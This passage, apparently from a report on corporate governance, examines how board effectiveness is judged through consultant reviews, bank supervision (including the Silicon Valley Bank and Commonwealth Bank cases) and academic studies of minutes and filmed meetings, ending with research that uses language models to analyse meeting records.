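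If those executives kept the figures to themselves, the other directors could not have told a reviewer about them, however candid they were. A reviewer might still have found the problem by asking managers in the construction business what worried them most and checking whether the board had heard about it. Such interviews would be among the most useful in a review of oversight, but a board that hears only good news is unlikely to suggest them.

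Blanchard-Smith and colleagues, a group of academics and governance specialists, saw nothing to suggest that Carillion's review was materially different from other companies' reviews. This is more troubling than evidence of a badly done review, because it means that a normal review could reach the same conclusion. The group asked the FRC to tell shareholders how far, if at all, they should rely on what companies publish about board evaluations.

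A member of the House of Lords named Linstock Limited as Carillion's reviewer and asked whether the government would regulate such firms (Henley, 2018, *Directors*). Lord Henley, answering for the government, pointed to the FRC's planned changes to the code but did not address regulating the firms. Three months later, the government invited the Chartered Governance Institute to work on improving reviews.

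According to the IoD's article, the consultancy that gave Carillion a clean bill of health also gave one to the Post Office before its own boardroom scandal. Two failures are not enough to condemn a reviewer. One firm can do a quarter of the work in this market, so the busiest reviewers will have reviewed many of the companies that later fail, even if their work is excellent. They may also have given warnings that never reached the annual report. To judge the firm fairly, somebody would need to see what it told all its clients in private.

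### The reviewers' code of practice

The Institute proposed a voluntary code of practice for reviewers in 2021. Firms that sign it commit to publishing their experience, their usual methods, their other services and their policy on long relationships with clients. They should also turn down work if they can't agree a scope that would allow a fair assessment. The code does not prescribe a method or minimum qualifications, because the Institute had found no evidence that any method produced better results than another and did not want to discourage new ones. It excludes firms that only supply questionnaires or software for a company to use itself.

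The code allows a reviewer to disclose what a client has revealed only if the reviewer discovers unlawful practices, or if a regulator or court demands the information. Suppose a reviewer tells the chemical company's board about the overdue valves and the board does nothing. Unless the delay breaks the law or an authority asks, the reviewer has to stay silent, even though people living beside the tanks would want to know.

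The Institute originally proposed that the government publish the code or find an owner for it, and that a public register of reviewers open by the end of 2021. The owner would check that applicants had made the necessary disclosures but would not judge the quality of their work. The Investment Association wanted a body independent of the reviewers to monitor compliance and handle complaints.

The Institute now offers training and accreditation itself. According to the IoD, the Institute's list of accredited firms has only 16 names, half the number of reviewers that FTSE 350 companies had used in a single year. Moynihan supports the scheme but wants minimum standards for all reviewers because, he says, some don't interview the board at all. Under the 2023 guidance, companies should disclose whether their reviewer is accredited or otherwise follows the code. They should also name an independent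 board member to whom the reviewer can take a problem. Naming this person is probably more useful than another disclosure, because it lets the reviewer report a problem with the chair to someone else.

### Whether reviewed boards get better

In the 2018 parliamentary group survey, 85% of respondents were satisfied with their most recent review. That figure doesn't show whether reviewers helped boards face their problems, since companies might also be satisfied with a reviewer who politely ignored those problems.

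Directors describe some benefits that are easier to believe. One told Booth and Nordberg that an external report is a formal document, so "the board has to do something about it". Another said their board had examined itself beforehand and asked whether it could stand up to an outsider's inspection. If boards fix problems before the reviewer arrives, the requirement may do some good even when the review finds little. But one director said the reviewer's comments "really didn't help".

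There is little evidence about what happens after an evaluation. Booth and Nordberg cite a 2008 survey of 29 company secretaries at FTSE 350 companies, in which evaluations contributed to a director's resignation in nearly a third of cases. The survey predates the provision on external reviews, however, and a resignation may remove either a weak director or an awkward one. They also list a 2015 study that associated exemplary evaluations with higher profits. They conclude that the literature offers "much advice about conducting board evaluations, but little evidence".

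There are two simple ways to test reviewers' verdicts. Two firms could review the same board independently to see whether they reach the same verdict, although few companies would want to pay for both reviews. A busy reviewer could also use its old reports to check whether the boards it criticised went on to do worse than those it praised. The largest firms must have enough reports to start, but they have promised their clients confidentiality.

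## Bank supervisors examining boards

A reviewer hired by the board depends on it for access and can do little if the directors ignore the report. Banks also answer to a supervisor, a public authority that examines them continuously and can order changes. Governments give supervisors unusual powers because a failing bank can harm depositors, other banks and taxpayers who had no say in its decisions.

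### What supervisors can do that reviewers cannot

A supervisor can demand several years of board papers and minutes and compare what managers told the directors with what the managers knew at the time. Examiners can interview directors separately, question staff several levels below the chief executive, and sit in on meetings. In many countries the supervisor can also block a director's appointment. If a board is weak, the supervisor can set a deadline for improvement, restrict the bank's business, or make the bank hold more capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses).

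Supervisors' most useful advantage may be that they return to the same bank. A board can put on a good discussion for one visit, but it will have a much harder time explaining why a problem that directors promised to fix two years ago is still there. However, directors may say less to a supervisor, who can penalise the bank, than to a reviewer they are paying.

### The European Central Bank's assessment

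The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and it begins assessing their boards before new directors take office. The appointing bank checks each candidate first. The ECB then acts as a "gatekeeper", as A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments* puts it. It considers the candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and whether the board as a whole would have the knowledge it needs. These assessments are confidential, so the public rarely learns why a candidate withdrew.

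Once the director is in office, a team from the ECB and the national authorities follows the bank throughout the year. The team reads board papers and minutes, meets directors, and can compare the bank with others of similar size. According to Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the ECB has also examined selected banks more closely in "risk culture deep dives". Risk culture means, roughly, how people in the bank behave when taking a risk would be profitable or reporting one would be awkward.

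The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) explains that the evidence then goes into a yearly review of the whole bank, in which governance and risk management form one part. Supervisors score the bank and write to it about its weaknesses and the changes they want. A poor result can increase the capital the bank must hold. The following year's team checks what the bank has done, and the ECB (2024) has warned that it will use all its supervisory tools where banks leave findings unresolved.

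The ECB put out a draft guide for consultation in July 2024, meant to replace a much shorter statement from 2016. It lists good practices and red flags in governance, behaviour and culture, according to Mondaq's *ECB's draft guide on governance and risk culture*. A common list should make supervisors' judgments more reliable, because those in Madrid and Frankfurt will at least be looking for the same things. But banks can also use the list to work out what to show supervisors. If supervisors check the minutes for evidence of challenge, a company secretary can easily write the minutes to include it.

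The ECB publishes much less about boards than it knows. Board effectiveness and diversity were a focus of its supervision from 2022 to 2024, according to its notes to the press (ECB, 2024). It concluded publicly that banks had made progress but needed to keep working on governance standards. An investor can't tell from this which boards are weak.

### Psychologists in Dutch boardrooms

After the financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began separate examinations of behaviour and culture, and hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its ordinary examiners. A team typically reads the board's papers, surveys staff, interviews directors one at a time and watches a meeting. The observers are less interested in the decision than in how the directors reach it, including who speaks, who interrupts and what happens when someone asks a question the chief executive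 doesn't like.

Suppose a bank's directors all tell the psychologists that anyone can speak freely. At a board meeting, a director asks the head of risk whether the bank is lending too much against offices. The chief executive answers for him, the chair moves on, and nobody returns to the question. In the survey, half the risk department says that bad news is unwelcome at the top. Any one of these observations might mislead, but together they make a fairly convincing case that the board isn't hearing from its head of risk.

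The examiners then describe the pattern to the board and ask whether the directors recognise it. This gives the directors a chance to correct a misreading. It also lets a dominant chief executive explain the pattern away, so the supervisor needs to return to check whether anything has changed. The method still depends heavily on the observers' judgement, a difficulty that also arises in a video study of board chairs with a co-author from the Dutch central bank.

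### The Federal Reserve's criteria

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, also supervises banks. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021) applies to American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $100 billion in assets. Under the guidance, an effective board sets a clear strategy and decides how much risk the company should take, tells managers what information it needs, holds them accountable, supports the independence of the risk and audit departments, and has members and committees suited to the company's size and complexity. Examiners use these criteria when they rate a company's governance and controls. The guidance remains in the Fed's compendium of rules, but examiners now apply it under new instructions. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) revised principles that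 the Fed had issued six months earlier to direct staff towards material financial risks rather than processes and documentation. Much of what an examiner can see of a board is process and documentation, so examiners may make fewer findings about boards even if boards don't improve.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. According to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Over 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they tried to withdraw about $42 billion, and the bank failed the next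 day.

Examiners had graded the bank's management every year on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. From 2022 they also rated governance and controls at its parent company under the system for large institutions.

| Date | Rating of management or governance |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Management "Satisfactory-2" at both the bank and its parent |
| August 2022 | Management "Less-than-Satisfactory-3" at the bank; governance and controls "Deficient-1" at the parent |
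| January 2023 | Governance and controls still "Deficient-1" |

"Deficient-1" means that a company's ability to stay sound through a range of conditions is at significant risk. "Deficient-2", the next grade down, means that the company's soundness is already under threat. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, concluded that supervisors should have considered Deficient-2 by early 2023. But staff discussed the existing grade that January and had no concerns about it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

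The best evidence about Silicon Valley Bank's board is a letter that examiners sent to its directors on May 31, 2022, more than nine months before the bank failed, so hindsight can't have influenced it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2023) wrote that the board had not provided effective oversight. Its members lacked experience with risk at large banks and had not sufficiently challenged the information managers gave them. The risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other executives present. Directors also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, the two people most likely to report problems with his management.

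This is far more specific than a typical published summary of a board review. The examiners gave the board until August 31 to produce a plan for holding managers accountable, meeting privately with the heads of risk and audit, recruiting better-qualified directors, and training its existing ones.

The examiners were right about the board but did not understand what would destroy the bank. None of the actions they required in that letter specifically addressed rising interest rates or the risk that depositors would all leave together. A separate examination in November 2021 had produced six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it, yet supervisors still rated liquidity satisfactory. The bank had also breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Reviewing what directors did after each breach would have tested their oversight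 more directly than asking about their training.

In a letter introducing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) said that the board had failed to oversee senior leaders and hold them accountable, and that supervisors had failed to act forcefully enough. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the liquidity problems until November 2022. It also reports that directors put short-term profits ahead of managing risk and often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

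The supervisors did not perform much better. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required improvements, including in the board's oversight, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

The Fed is now having Silicon Valley Bank's failure reviewed again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* notes that Fed staff did the first review quickly and with a limited scope. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced in March that it had hired an outside firm (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). Senators alleged in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the firm has a conflict of interest.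 The firm had just issued a report on bank supervision chaired by Randal Quarles, who ran supervision at the Fed during much of the bank's growth. The allegation does not show that the new review will be wrong, but supervisors who choose their own reviewer raise the same doubts as boards that do so.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In August 2017, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, the largest of them. The bank had been through several scandals, and Australia's financial crime agency had just sued it over repeated breaches of anti-money-laundering laws. APRA appointed a panel of John Laker, Jillian Broadbent and Graeme Samuel. Staff from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman did much of the fieldwork.

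Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, drew on several kinds of evidence. In a little over six months, the inquiry:

- interviewed more than 90 current and former directors and staff, including the recent chairs of the main board committees;
- read more than 10,000 documents, including board papers, minutes, audit reports and emails;
- sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 staff, of whom about 6,000 replied;
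- held 11 focus groups with about 110 managers, chosen at random from several parts of the bank.

The panel's most telling evidence about the board concerns its audit committee. The bank's internal auditors rated their most serious findings "Red" and issued three Red reports on money laundering controls, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the third, they warned that significant problems from the first two remained unsolved. Committee members did not routinely receive the Red reports, and hardly any apart from the chair asked for detailed audit reports. They relied on a summary that the chair and the auditors introduced. The managers responsible for the problems did not routinely have to appear before the committee to explain themselves.

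The committees also shared information poorly. The audit committee discussed the second Red report but did not formally ask the risk committee to consider its implications for the bank. Members who sat only on the risk committee could not remember receiving any of the Red reports on money laundering. Some participants felt that the risk committee's chair and the chief risk officer had already held the real meeting before the committee met.

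The case against the directors is stronger at Commonwealth Bank than at Carillion, where the worst figures may never have reached the non-executives. At Commonwealth Bank, the board's audit committee received summaries of the warnings and could have asked for the rest. The directors did not always get a fair picture, however. The panel found no systematic attempt to mislead the board, but one update to the audit committee included essentially only the good parts of an outside review.

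The bank directors' yearly self-assessments repeatedly found that the audit committee functioned well, and in interviews directors and senior executives called the bank's governance very effective. Some described the audit committee as "slick" and "world class". The panel, made up of outsiders with full access, judged aspects of the same governance to be "below mature practice". The self-assessments were still useful, because they helped to show that directors did not challenge executives enough.

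The panel knew about the scandals when it read the files, so hindsight bias may have affected its verdict. But the auditors had given the Red rating themselves, before the lawsuit. The panel also had a tie to the regulator, as Laker had chaired APRA until 2014 and the inquiry covered roughly the five years before 2018. APRA had asked the panel to find out what was wrong at the bank, but not whether APRA should have noticed sooner.

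The findings had consequences that no hired reviewer could impose. APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018), and accepted a legally enforceable undertaking from the bank (APRA, 2018). Commonwealth Bank says it has since addressed all 35 of the panel's recommendations, which is good evidence of effort. However, a board can adopt every recommended procedure and still fail to ask for the next Red report.

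### Secrecy

The public can read these details about the two banks only because one failed and the other was in serious public trouble. The examiners' letter to Silicon Valley Bank's directors warned that anyone who disclosed it without permission could face criminal penalties. The bank's investors and depositors therefore did not know that supervisors considered the board's oversight inadequate. The letter also said it was "not an audit and should not be considered as such", so even the directors were not supposed to treat it as assurance.

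Bank supervisors have a better reason than most reviewers to keep their findings secret. If they announced that a bank's board was failing, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that the directors still had time to fix. Secrecy also encourages managers to hand over embarrassing documents. However, it prevents outsiders from seeing when supervisors are too lenient and from pressing a board to act on confidential findings. Publishing ratings after several years would reduce these problems without causing many runs.

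### Why supervisors hesitate to downgrade

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had doubts about its governance long before they changed its rating. A new, larger team noticed serious weaknesses in late 2021, but their colleagues had rated management satisfactory that May. According to the Fed's review, the team was reluctant to reverse that rating within seven months without more examination work. Staff in Washington let the team delay the next rating so it could gather enough support for a downgrade. Supervisors also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them.

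The review found that supervisors had let the bank's strong financial performance, and the lack of losses so far from its weak controls, offset their concerns about governance. This defeats much of the purpose of rating a board separately. Anyone can read a bank's profits in its accounts, and those profits may be excellent until a growing danger that the board has neglected causes losses.

Some caution is reasonable, since a downgrade can restrict a bank's business and an unfair one does harm. But the reluctance seems to be an old problem. In observations on its own oversight, the Federal Reserve quotes an earlier finding that examiners often decided to act too late to reverse a bank's decline.

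Ratings can also change because the supervisor changes the scale. About 80% of American banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Under the Fed's revised system, a large bank's parent company can count as well managed with one "Deficient-1" rating if its other two ratings are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had that combination in August 2022.

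### Whether the ratings predict failure

Bank failures are common enough to test whether supervisors' ratings predict them, while the accidents that other boards are supposed to prevent are usually too rare for such a test. Hundreds of American banks failed in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose a rating had divided all banks into two equal halves, and 300 banks later failed, 200 of them from the lower-rated half. If the rating had no predictive value, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be less than one in a million. With only fifteen failures, a split of ten to five would be very weak evidence that the rating worked.

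The result would depend heavily on the date of the ratings used in the test. Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's management less than satisfactory six months before the bank failed, but had still rated it satisfactory a year before the failure. The bank would therefore count as a success for supervisors only if the test used the later rating. The earlier rating matters more for preventing failures, because a board needs time to replace executives, sell risky assets or find new capital.

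A fair test would also have to show that the management rating adds information beyond the bank's published accounts. If examiners mark management down after losses appear, they will seem to predict failures that any investor could foresee. The test should therefore compare banks with similar profits, capital and deposits but different management ratings. Even then, it would measure managers as well as directors, because the traditional rating covers both.

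Successful supervision can make an accurate rating look wrong. If examiners criticise a board and its directors fix the problem, the bank survives and the rating counts as a false alarm in the test. Researchers could partly allow for this by checking which boards acted on the criticism, but they would need supervisors' confidential files on both surviving and failed banks.

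## Researchers observing boards and reading their minutes

Supervisors observe many boards but publish little about them. Academic researchers want to publish what they see, which makes boards warier of letting them in. The few who have gained access have counted votes, filmed meetings and sorted directors' questions into types. Most of their work is about boards during ordinary business, before anyone knows whether something will go wrong, so it is less prone to hindsight bias than an inquiry after a scandal.

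### Getting into the boardroom

A board has little to gain from letting a researcher record what its directors say. The notes could reach a competitor or an angry shareholder's lawyer, and few directors want anyone to study the questions they regret asking. In *Opening the ‘black box’*, Watson, Husband and Ireland (2020) reviewed studies based on watching boards at work and found that most dealt with non-profit bodies such as hospital trusts, colleges and sports organisations. They suspect that companies are harder to get into and more sensitive about this kind of research.

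A powerful backer can help researchers get access to a board. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of Israeli state companies with permission from the authority that represents the government as a shareholder. Other researchers offer the board something in return for access. Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer, in *An Observational Analysis of the Impact of Board Dynamics and Directors’ Participation*, filmed two Australian boards and gave them feedback on what they could improve. All the directors consented in writing, and anyone in the room could stop the filming.

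Researchers usually have to promise not to name the companies. Anonymity makes directors more willing to be observed, but it prevents outsiders from looking up what later happened to a company whose board ignored a warning. The researchers could do this, but they would need to wait years and follow far more boards than anyone has yet filmed.

### Interviews

Interviews are much easier to arrange than observation, and they can cover conversations outside the meeting, as Boivie and colleagues' interviews did. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that interviews depend on what directors remember and are willing to disclose, and that directors may have an inflated view of their own contribution.

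Pugliese and colleagues add that directors may be unaware of some of the ways their group goes wrong. Suppose all ten directors of the chemical company privately worry about the overdue relief valves, but each assumes the others are satisfied because nobody has raised the matter. If an interviewer asks how the board feels about safety, all ten may sincerely answer that the board is satisfied. An interviewer might discover the mistake by asking each director about their own worries, but would have to know to ask that question.

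### The minutes of eleven companies

Companies know that a court may read their minutes. Strine (2024) observes in *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* that Delaware's judges give more weight to thorough minutes, so a company secretary has much more reason to record careful deliberation than quarrels.

The Israeli minutes are unusually full because they record what each person said and the companies handed them over uncensored. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained 4,758 pages from eleven companies, covering one year at each between 2007 and 2009. The state wholly owned nine of them and held about half the shares in the other two. In 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, the directors dealt with 2,459 items, each either a decision or an update from management.

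Schwartz-Ziv coded every item by hand and went over her coding at least twice. She recorded the topic, whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal, whether the directors voted together, and whether they asked for more information or changed the plan. Most of the percentages in the table are averages across the eleven companies.

| What Schwartz-Ziv coded | How often |
|---|---|
| The topic was supervisory | 67% of items |
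| The board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| The board wholly or partly rejected the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| The vote was not unanimous | 3.3% of decisions |
| The board asked for further information or an update | 8% of items |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of items |
| The board rejected a proposal, asked for more or took an initiative | 19% of items, in 63% of meetings |

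The paper reports a very low rate of 3.3%, but the abstract describes it as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, while the body describes it as the rate of split votes.

The 67% figure describes what was on the agenda, not what directors did to oversee management. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach classed an item as supervisory based on its topic. Approving the minutes of an earlier meeting and choosing someone to chair the meeting counted as supervisory, but strategy, the budget and the firing of executives did not. A board that spent an hour discussing whether to fire its chief executive would therefore have lowered its supervisory share.

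Directors shared responsibility with managers for the lack of options. Some directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. One board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions that would have produced dramatically different results. The directors refused to choose and told the people who disagreed to settle it among themselves. They decided only after the dispute had continued for several months.

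The last row of the table can make the same boards look active or passive, depending on whether one counts meetings or items. Meetings covered about six items on average, and directors intervened on roughly one item in five, so most meetings included at least one intervention even though most items passed without one. The interventions also varied greatly in importance. In one case that Schwartz-Ziv counted as a "major initiative", a board spent parts of two meetings rewriting the company's policy on which employees should get a car.

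The differences between companies may be more useful than the averages. Directors asked for further information on 1% of items at one company and 21% at another. A measure that varies this much might help distinguish inquisitive boards from incurious ones. But only one person did the coding, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have reached the same counts.

### Why boards so rarely vote no

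Two of the Israeli boards thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. The first told its chief executive to propose a smaller one. When the second objected, its chief executive replied that he regarded its interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget he wanted. The researchers coded the first board as disagreeing with its chief executive and the second as agreeing, although both had thought the budget much too large.

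Boivie and colleagues' interviews showed that a unanimous vote may also follow changes that directors won before the meeting. A researcher counting dissent would not credit the board for those changes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often disagreed during the discussion, but that those in the minority often voted with the majority.

The most forceful oversight in the study took place without a vote. A young chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at running the company day to day. As the operating figures worsened, he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so more than once. He found another position, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. The researchers learned the full story partly by interviewing directors. The board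 deserves credit for getting rid of him, but it had also put up with the missing figures for a long time.

A high rate of dissent is not a reliable sign of good oversight either. Each additional director at a meeting raised the likelihood of disagreement with the chief executive by 20% and of a split vote by 28%. A rating that rewarded dissent would therefore tend to favour large boards, whether or not they made better decisions.

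The companies were also unusual. Ministers chose the directors, who typically earned between $185 and $350 per meeting. Reappointment did not depend on how well the directors or the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active, but they think relations between boards and chief executives are probably similar elsewhere.

Evidence from Italy suggests that low dissent is not limited to Israeli state companies. The Italian stock exchange requires listed companies to publish their minutes when the board votes on something that could move the share price. Bonini and Lagasio (2022), in *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*, collected 884 of these minutes from 2004 to 2016 and found short discussions and very little dissent. They think the boards may have been ineffective, or may have made some decisions outside meetings. Decisions made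 outside meetings worry them too, because directors often get their papers shortly before a meeting, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a conversation outside it. Companies may also have left disagreements out of the minutes because they knew investors would read them.

### Filming the meeting

An observer at a board meeting can hear arguments that the minutes omit and notice who stays silent. Watson and colleagues report that most observers have found that boards tend to be passive. In a typical example, a researcher watched 15 meetings of a British hospital trust's board over 18 months, and most of the time went to informing the outside directors and approving proposals. A single observer taking notes has to decide on the spot what is important, whereas researchers with video can watch an exchange again and change their minds about it.

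Pugliese and colleagues filmed three meetings at each of two small member-owned organisations, which they called Green and Red. They recorded 6.5 hours at Green and 14 at Red, and used the footage to study how long each director spoke, who took turns with whom and who stayed silent. After each agenda item, the people in the room filled in a short survey that asked, among other things, how good the discussion had been.

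On most agenda items a few directors did most of the talking, but they were not always the same ones. Judging directors by how much they talk overall can therefore mislead, because someone who is silent on the accounts may lead the discussion of safety. *Inside the boardroom*, a companion paper by Bezemer, Nicholson and Pugliese (2014), likewise found that meetings that looked alike varied a lot from one agenda item to the next.

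Directors rated the board as more effective when participation was more even and inclusive. But people tend to enjoy meetings in which they get to speak, so the ratings may partly reflect how pleasant the discussion was. Even participation may also be the wrong aim for some subjects. When the chemical company's board discusses its valves, the former refinery manager should probably talk for much longer than any of the nine colleagues who have never seen one. Pugliese and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the boards made good decisions, and three meetings would rarely be enough to provide one.

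The chair's behaviour also seems to matter, though cause and effect are hard to separate. Bezemer, Nicholson and Pugliese (2018), in *The Influence of Board Chairs on Director Engagement*, studied film from three companies and found that directors were less engaged when the chair was more involved. A chair who talks a lot leaves less time for everyone else, but may also be talking because nobody else will. The dates, hours of film and make-up of the boards indicate that two of the three companies were Green and Red, so the papers do not independently confirm one another, and much of what researchers know from filming boards comes from the same few boards.

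### Arguments with the chief executive

Another Australian project focused on disagreement. Five financial institutions asked the researchers to review their boards in 2013 and 2014, and *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, by Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues, uses the material from those reviews. The researchers filmed seven meetings, a little over 17 hours in total, and interviewed 39 outside directors and five executives.

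The team picked out 16 episodes, almost one an hour, in which at least one director disagreed substantially with the chief executive for a minute or more. Board votes alone would suggest less disagreement. Some chairs calmed things down and asked every director for a view, and those discussions tended to be open and productive. When chairs joined the argument or said nothing, the directors often quarrelled with each other without resolving anything.

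Veltrop and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological safety, directors' confidence that their colleagues will not embarrass or punish them for speaking up. Companies appoint outsiders partly for their different perspective from the chief executive's. But if other directors react badly whenever an outsider disagrees with the chief executive, the outsider may stop questioning him. A chair who invites and welcomes contributions makes this less likely. On this account, a well-qualified and fully independent director can still be a poor monitor on a board where she does not feel safe speaking up.

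With only sixteen episodes and five chairs, it is very hard to separate the effect of a chair's style from everything else about the company. The team therefore also surveyed 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards, along with their chief executives, and found a similar pattern. The survey makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to five Australian boards, but it can't rule out that chairs find it easier to be welcoming when their directors already trust each other.

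The companies had also selected themselves by asking for a review. Such boards may be unusually keen to improve or already in some trouble, and their directors know that the people filming them will also evaluate them. The researchers did not record the interviews because the subjects were so sensitive, and directors sometimes asked them to stop taking notes. The interviews helped the researchers interpret the footage, but confidentiality agreements prevent their publication, so readers cannot check some of the frankest evidence.

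### Whether cameras change what directors do

Almost all the directors in the Australian studies said the cameras made no difference. At the first meeting that Pugliese and colleagues filmed, someone asked whether their makeup was all right, but the jokes soon stopped. One director in the five-company study thought the chief executive had been quieter than usual, but none of the others agreed. When a board had the cameras switched off for a legal matter, the researchers saw no change in the discussion, but they were still sitting in the room. Evidence from the same directors with and without observers would be more convincing.

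In *Challenge in the boardroom*, Pernelet and Brennan (2023) studied three boards that must hold part of each meeting in public. They recorded nine meetings and found 418 questions from outside directors and 510 answers from managers. They sorted the questions into six broad categories and 48 narrower ones, and the answers into eight broad categories and 69 narrower ones. They started from an older scale of how strongly directors dissent, so the categories were meant to separate requests for facts from real challenges.

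Once the public had left, the amount of dissent changed, as did who asked the questions and what kinds of answers managers gave. Pernelet and Brennan conclude that the public sessions were largely a formality and that the boards did more substantive work in private. They also found that, even across both kinds of session, the three boards fell short of the robust challenge that regulators ask for. The comparison is imperfect because boards discuss their most sensitive business in private and would probably argue more about it anyway, and because the researchers were recording both parts. Still, it is a good reason to doubt directors who say that an audience has no effect on them.

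Classifying questions in this way is promising because the kind of question a director asked was associated with the kind of answer given. An assessor could use it to find out which questions lead a manager to name the tanks with overdue valves, and which lead only to a promise that everything is under control. This would take far more data than the study had, which was an average of about nine questions in each of 48 narrow categories, spread over three boards.

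### Language models as readers

Coding thousands of meetings by hand is impractical, so researchers have begun using language models to do it. They do not yet seem to have tried this on any large collection of company board minutes. The closest studies cover other committees and meetings.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes a one-page statement immediately after each meeting, minutes about three weeks later and a full transcript after five years. In *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak*, Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to label each sentence of the statements, and each speaker in the transcripts, as leaning towards tighter or looser policy. They counted a statement as containing dissent if it had at least one sentence leaning each way, and a transcript if it had at least one speaker leaning each way. They found dissent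 in 82% of transcripts but only 47% of statements. When a statement contained no dissent, the transcript of the same meeting did more than two-thirds of the time.

Part of the gap may come from length, because the model has many more chances to find two opposing views in a transcript of over a hundred pages. But there is also direct testimony that members hide their differences. One member, Daniel Tarullo, told colleagues in 2016 that he had abstained instead of dissenting because it was "institutionally important for us to project an ability to agree". Peskoff and colleagues thought that the minutes resembled the transcripts more closely than the statements did, which is some reassurance for researchers who have only minutes. However, the committee's members know that their transcripts will eventually be published, whereas a company board can usually edit its minutes without worrying that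 a transcript will contradict them.

Different language models can also give the same text different scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave models from seven companies the same 1,946 transcripts of calls in which analysts question the managers of large American firms. These calls are probably the closest public equivalent of a board questioning its executives. The models scored each call on qualities such as sentiment, clarity and integrity. On average, the rank correlation between two models was 0.52, where 1 means they ranked the calls in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity.

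Clearer instructions did not make the models agree. When Boustanifar and Mansouri told them to count the specific words in each answer, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the total, the correlation fell to 0.23. The models' stated confidence did not predict when they would agree. Averaging all seven models gave a dependable ranking on ten of the 13 measures, but dependable scores on only five. The models were cheap ones from late 2025, and newer ones agreed more, but not fully. A company that used one model to grade its directors' questions might therefore get a different grade if it switched supplier.

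It is safer to use the model only to find passages and to do the measuring by other means. In *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a model goes through the Federal Reserve's minutes one paragraph at a time and lists each view it finds, with the supporting quotation and any indication of how many members held it, but does not calculate a score. A human can check each quotation against the minutes, which is much easier than checking whether a board deserves 7 out of 10 for challenge. The method still can't recover what the minutes leave out, such as how many members shared the assessment of the risks to growth, which was missing in 41 of the 70 quarters tested.

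In the most relevant study for company boards, *What Do Investors Learn in Private Meetings?*, Becht, Franks and Wagner used a language model to analyse notes of 4,700 meetings that a large British asset manager held with companies between 2007 and 2015. In 1,285 of them, governance specialists typically met chairs and other outside directors. The model sorted the contents by topic and classed about two-thirds as impressions rather than hard facts.

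One of the notes describes a meeting with Carillion's chairman in December 2015, a year before the company's directors discussed the evaluation that called them "highly effective". The investor found him a "light touch". He had just returned from Lesotho via a spa in Thailand, and he admitted that the company "hadn't really made any progress" on strategy. The model correctly classified his busyness as a bad sign for his monitoring. Two weeks later, the asset manager's analyst downgraded the shares from "hold" to "sell".

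That note dates from more than two years before Carillion collapsed, so hindsight did not colour it, though hindsight may well have influenced the choice of example. The researchers have enough notes to check whether companies whose chairmen drew such remarks later did worse than the others. They would also need to check that the model reads the notes accurately. When they used it to look for confidential information, it flagged roughly 1% of meetings as at least moderately likely to contain some, and the researchers confirmed fewer than half of those when they read the notes themselves. Becht and colleagues also caution that the notes may not reflect the whole conversation.

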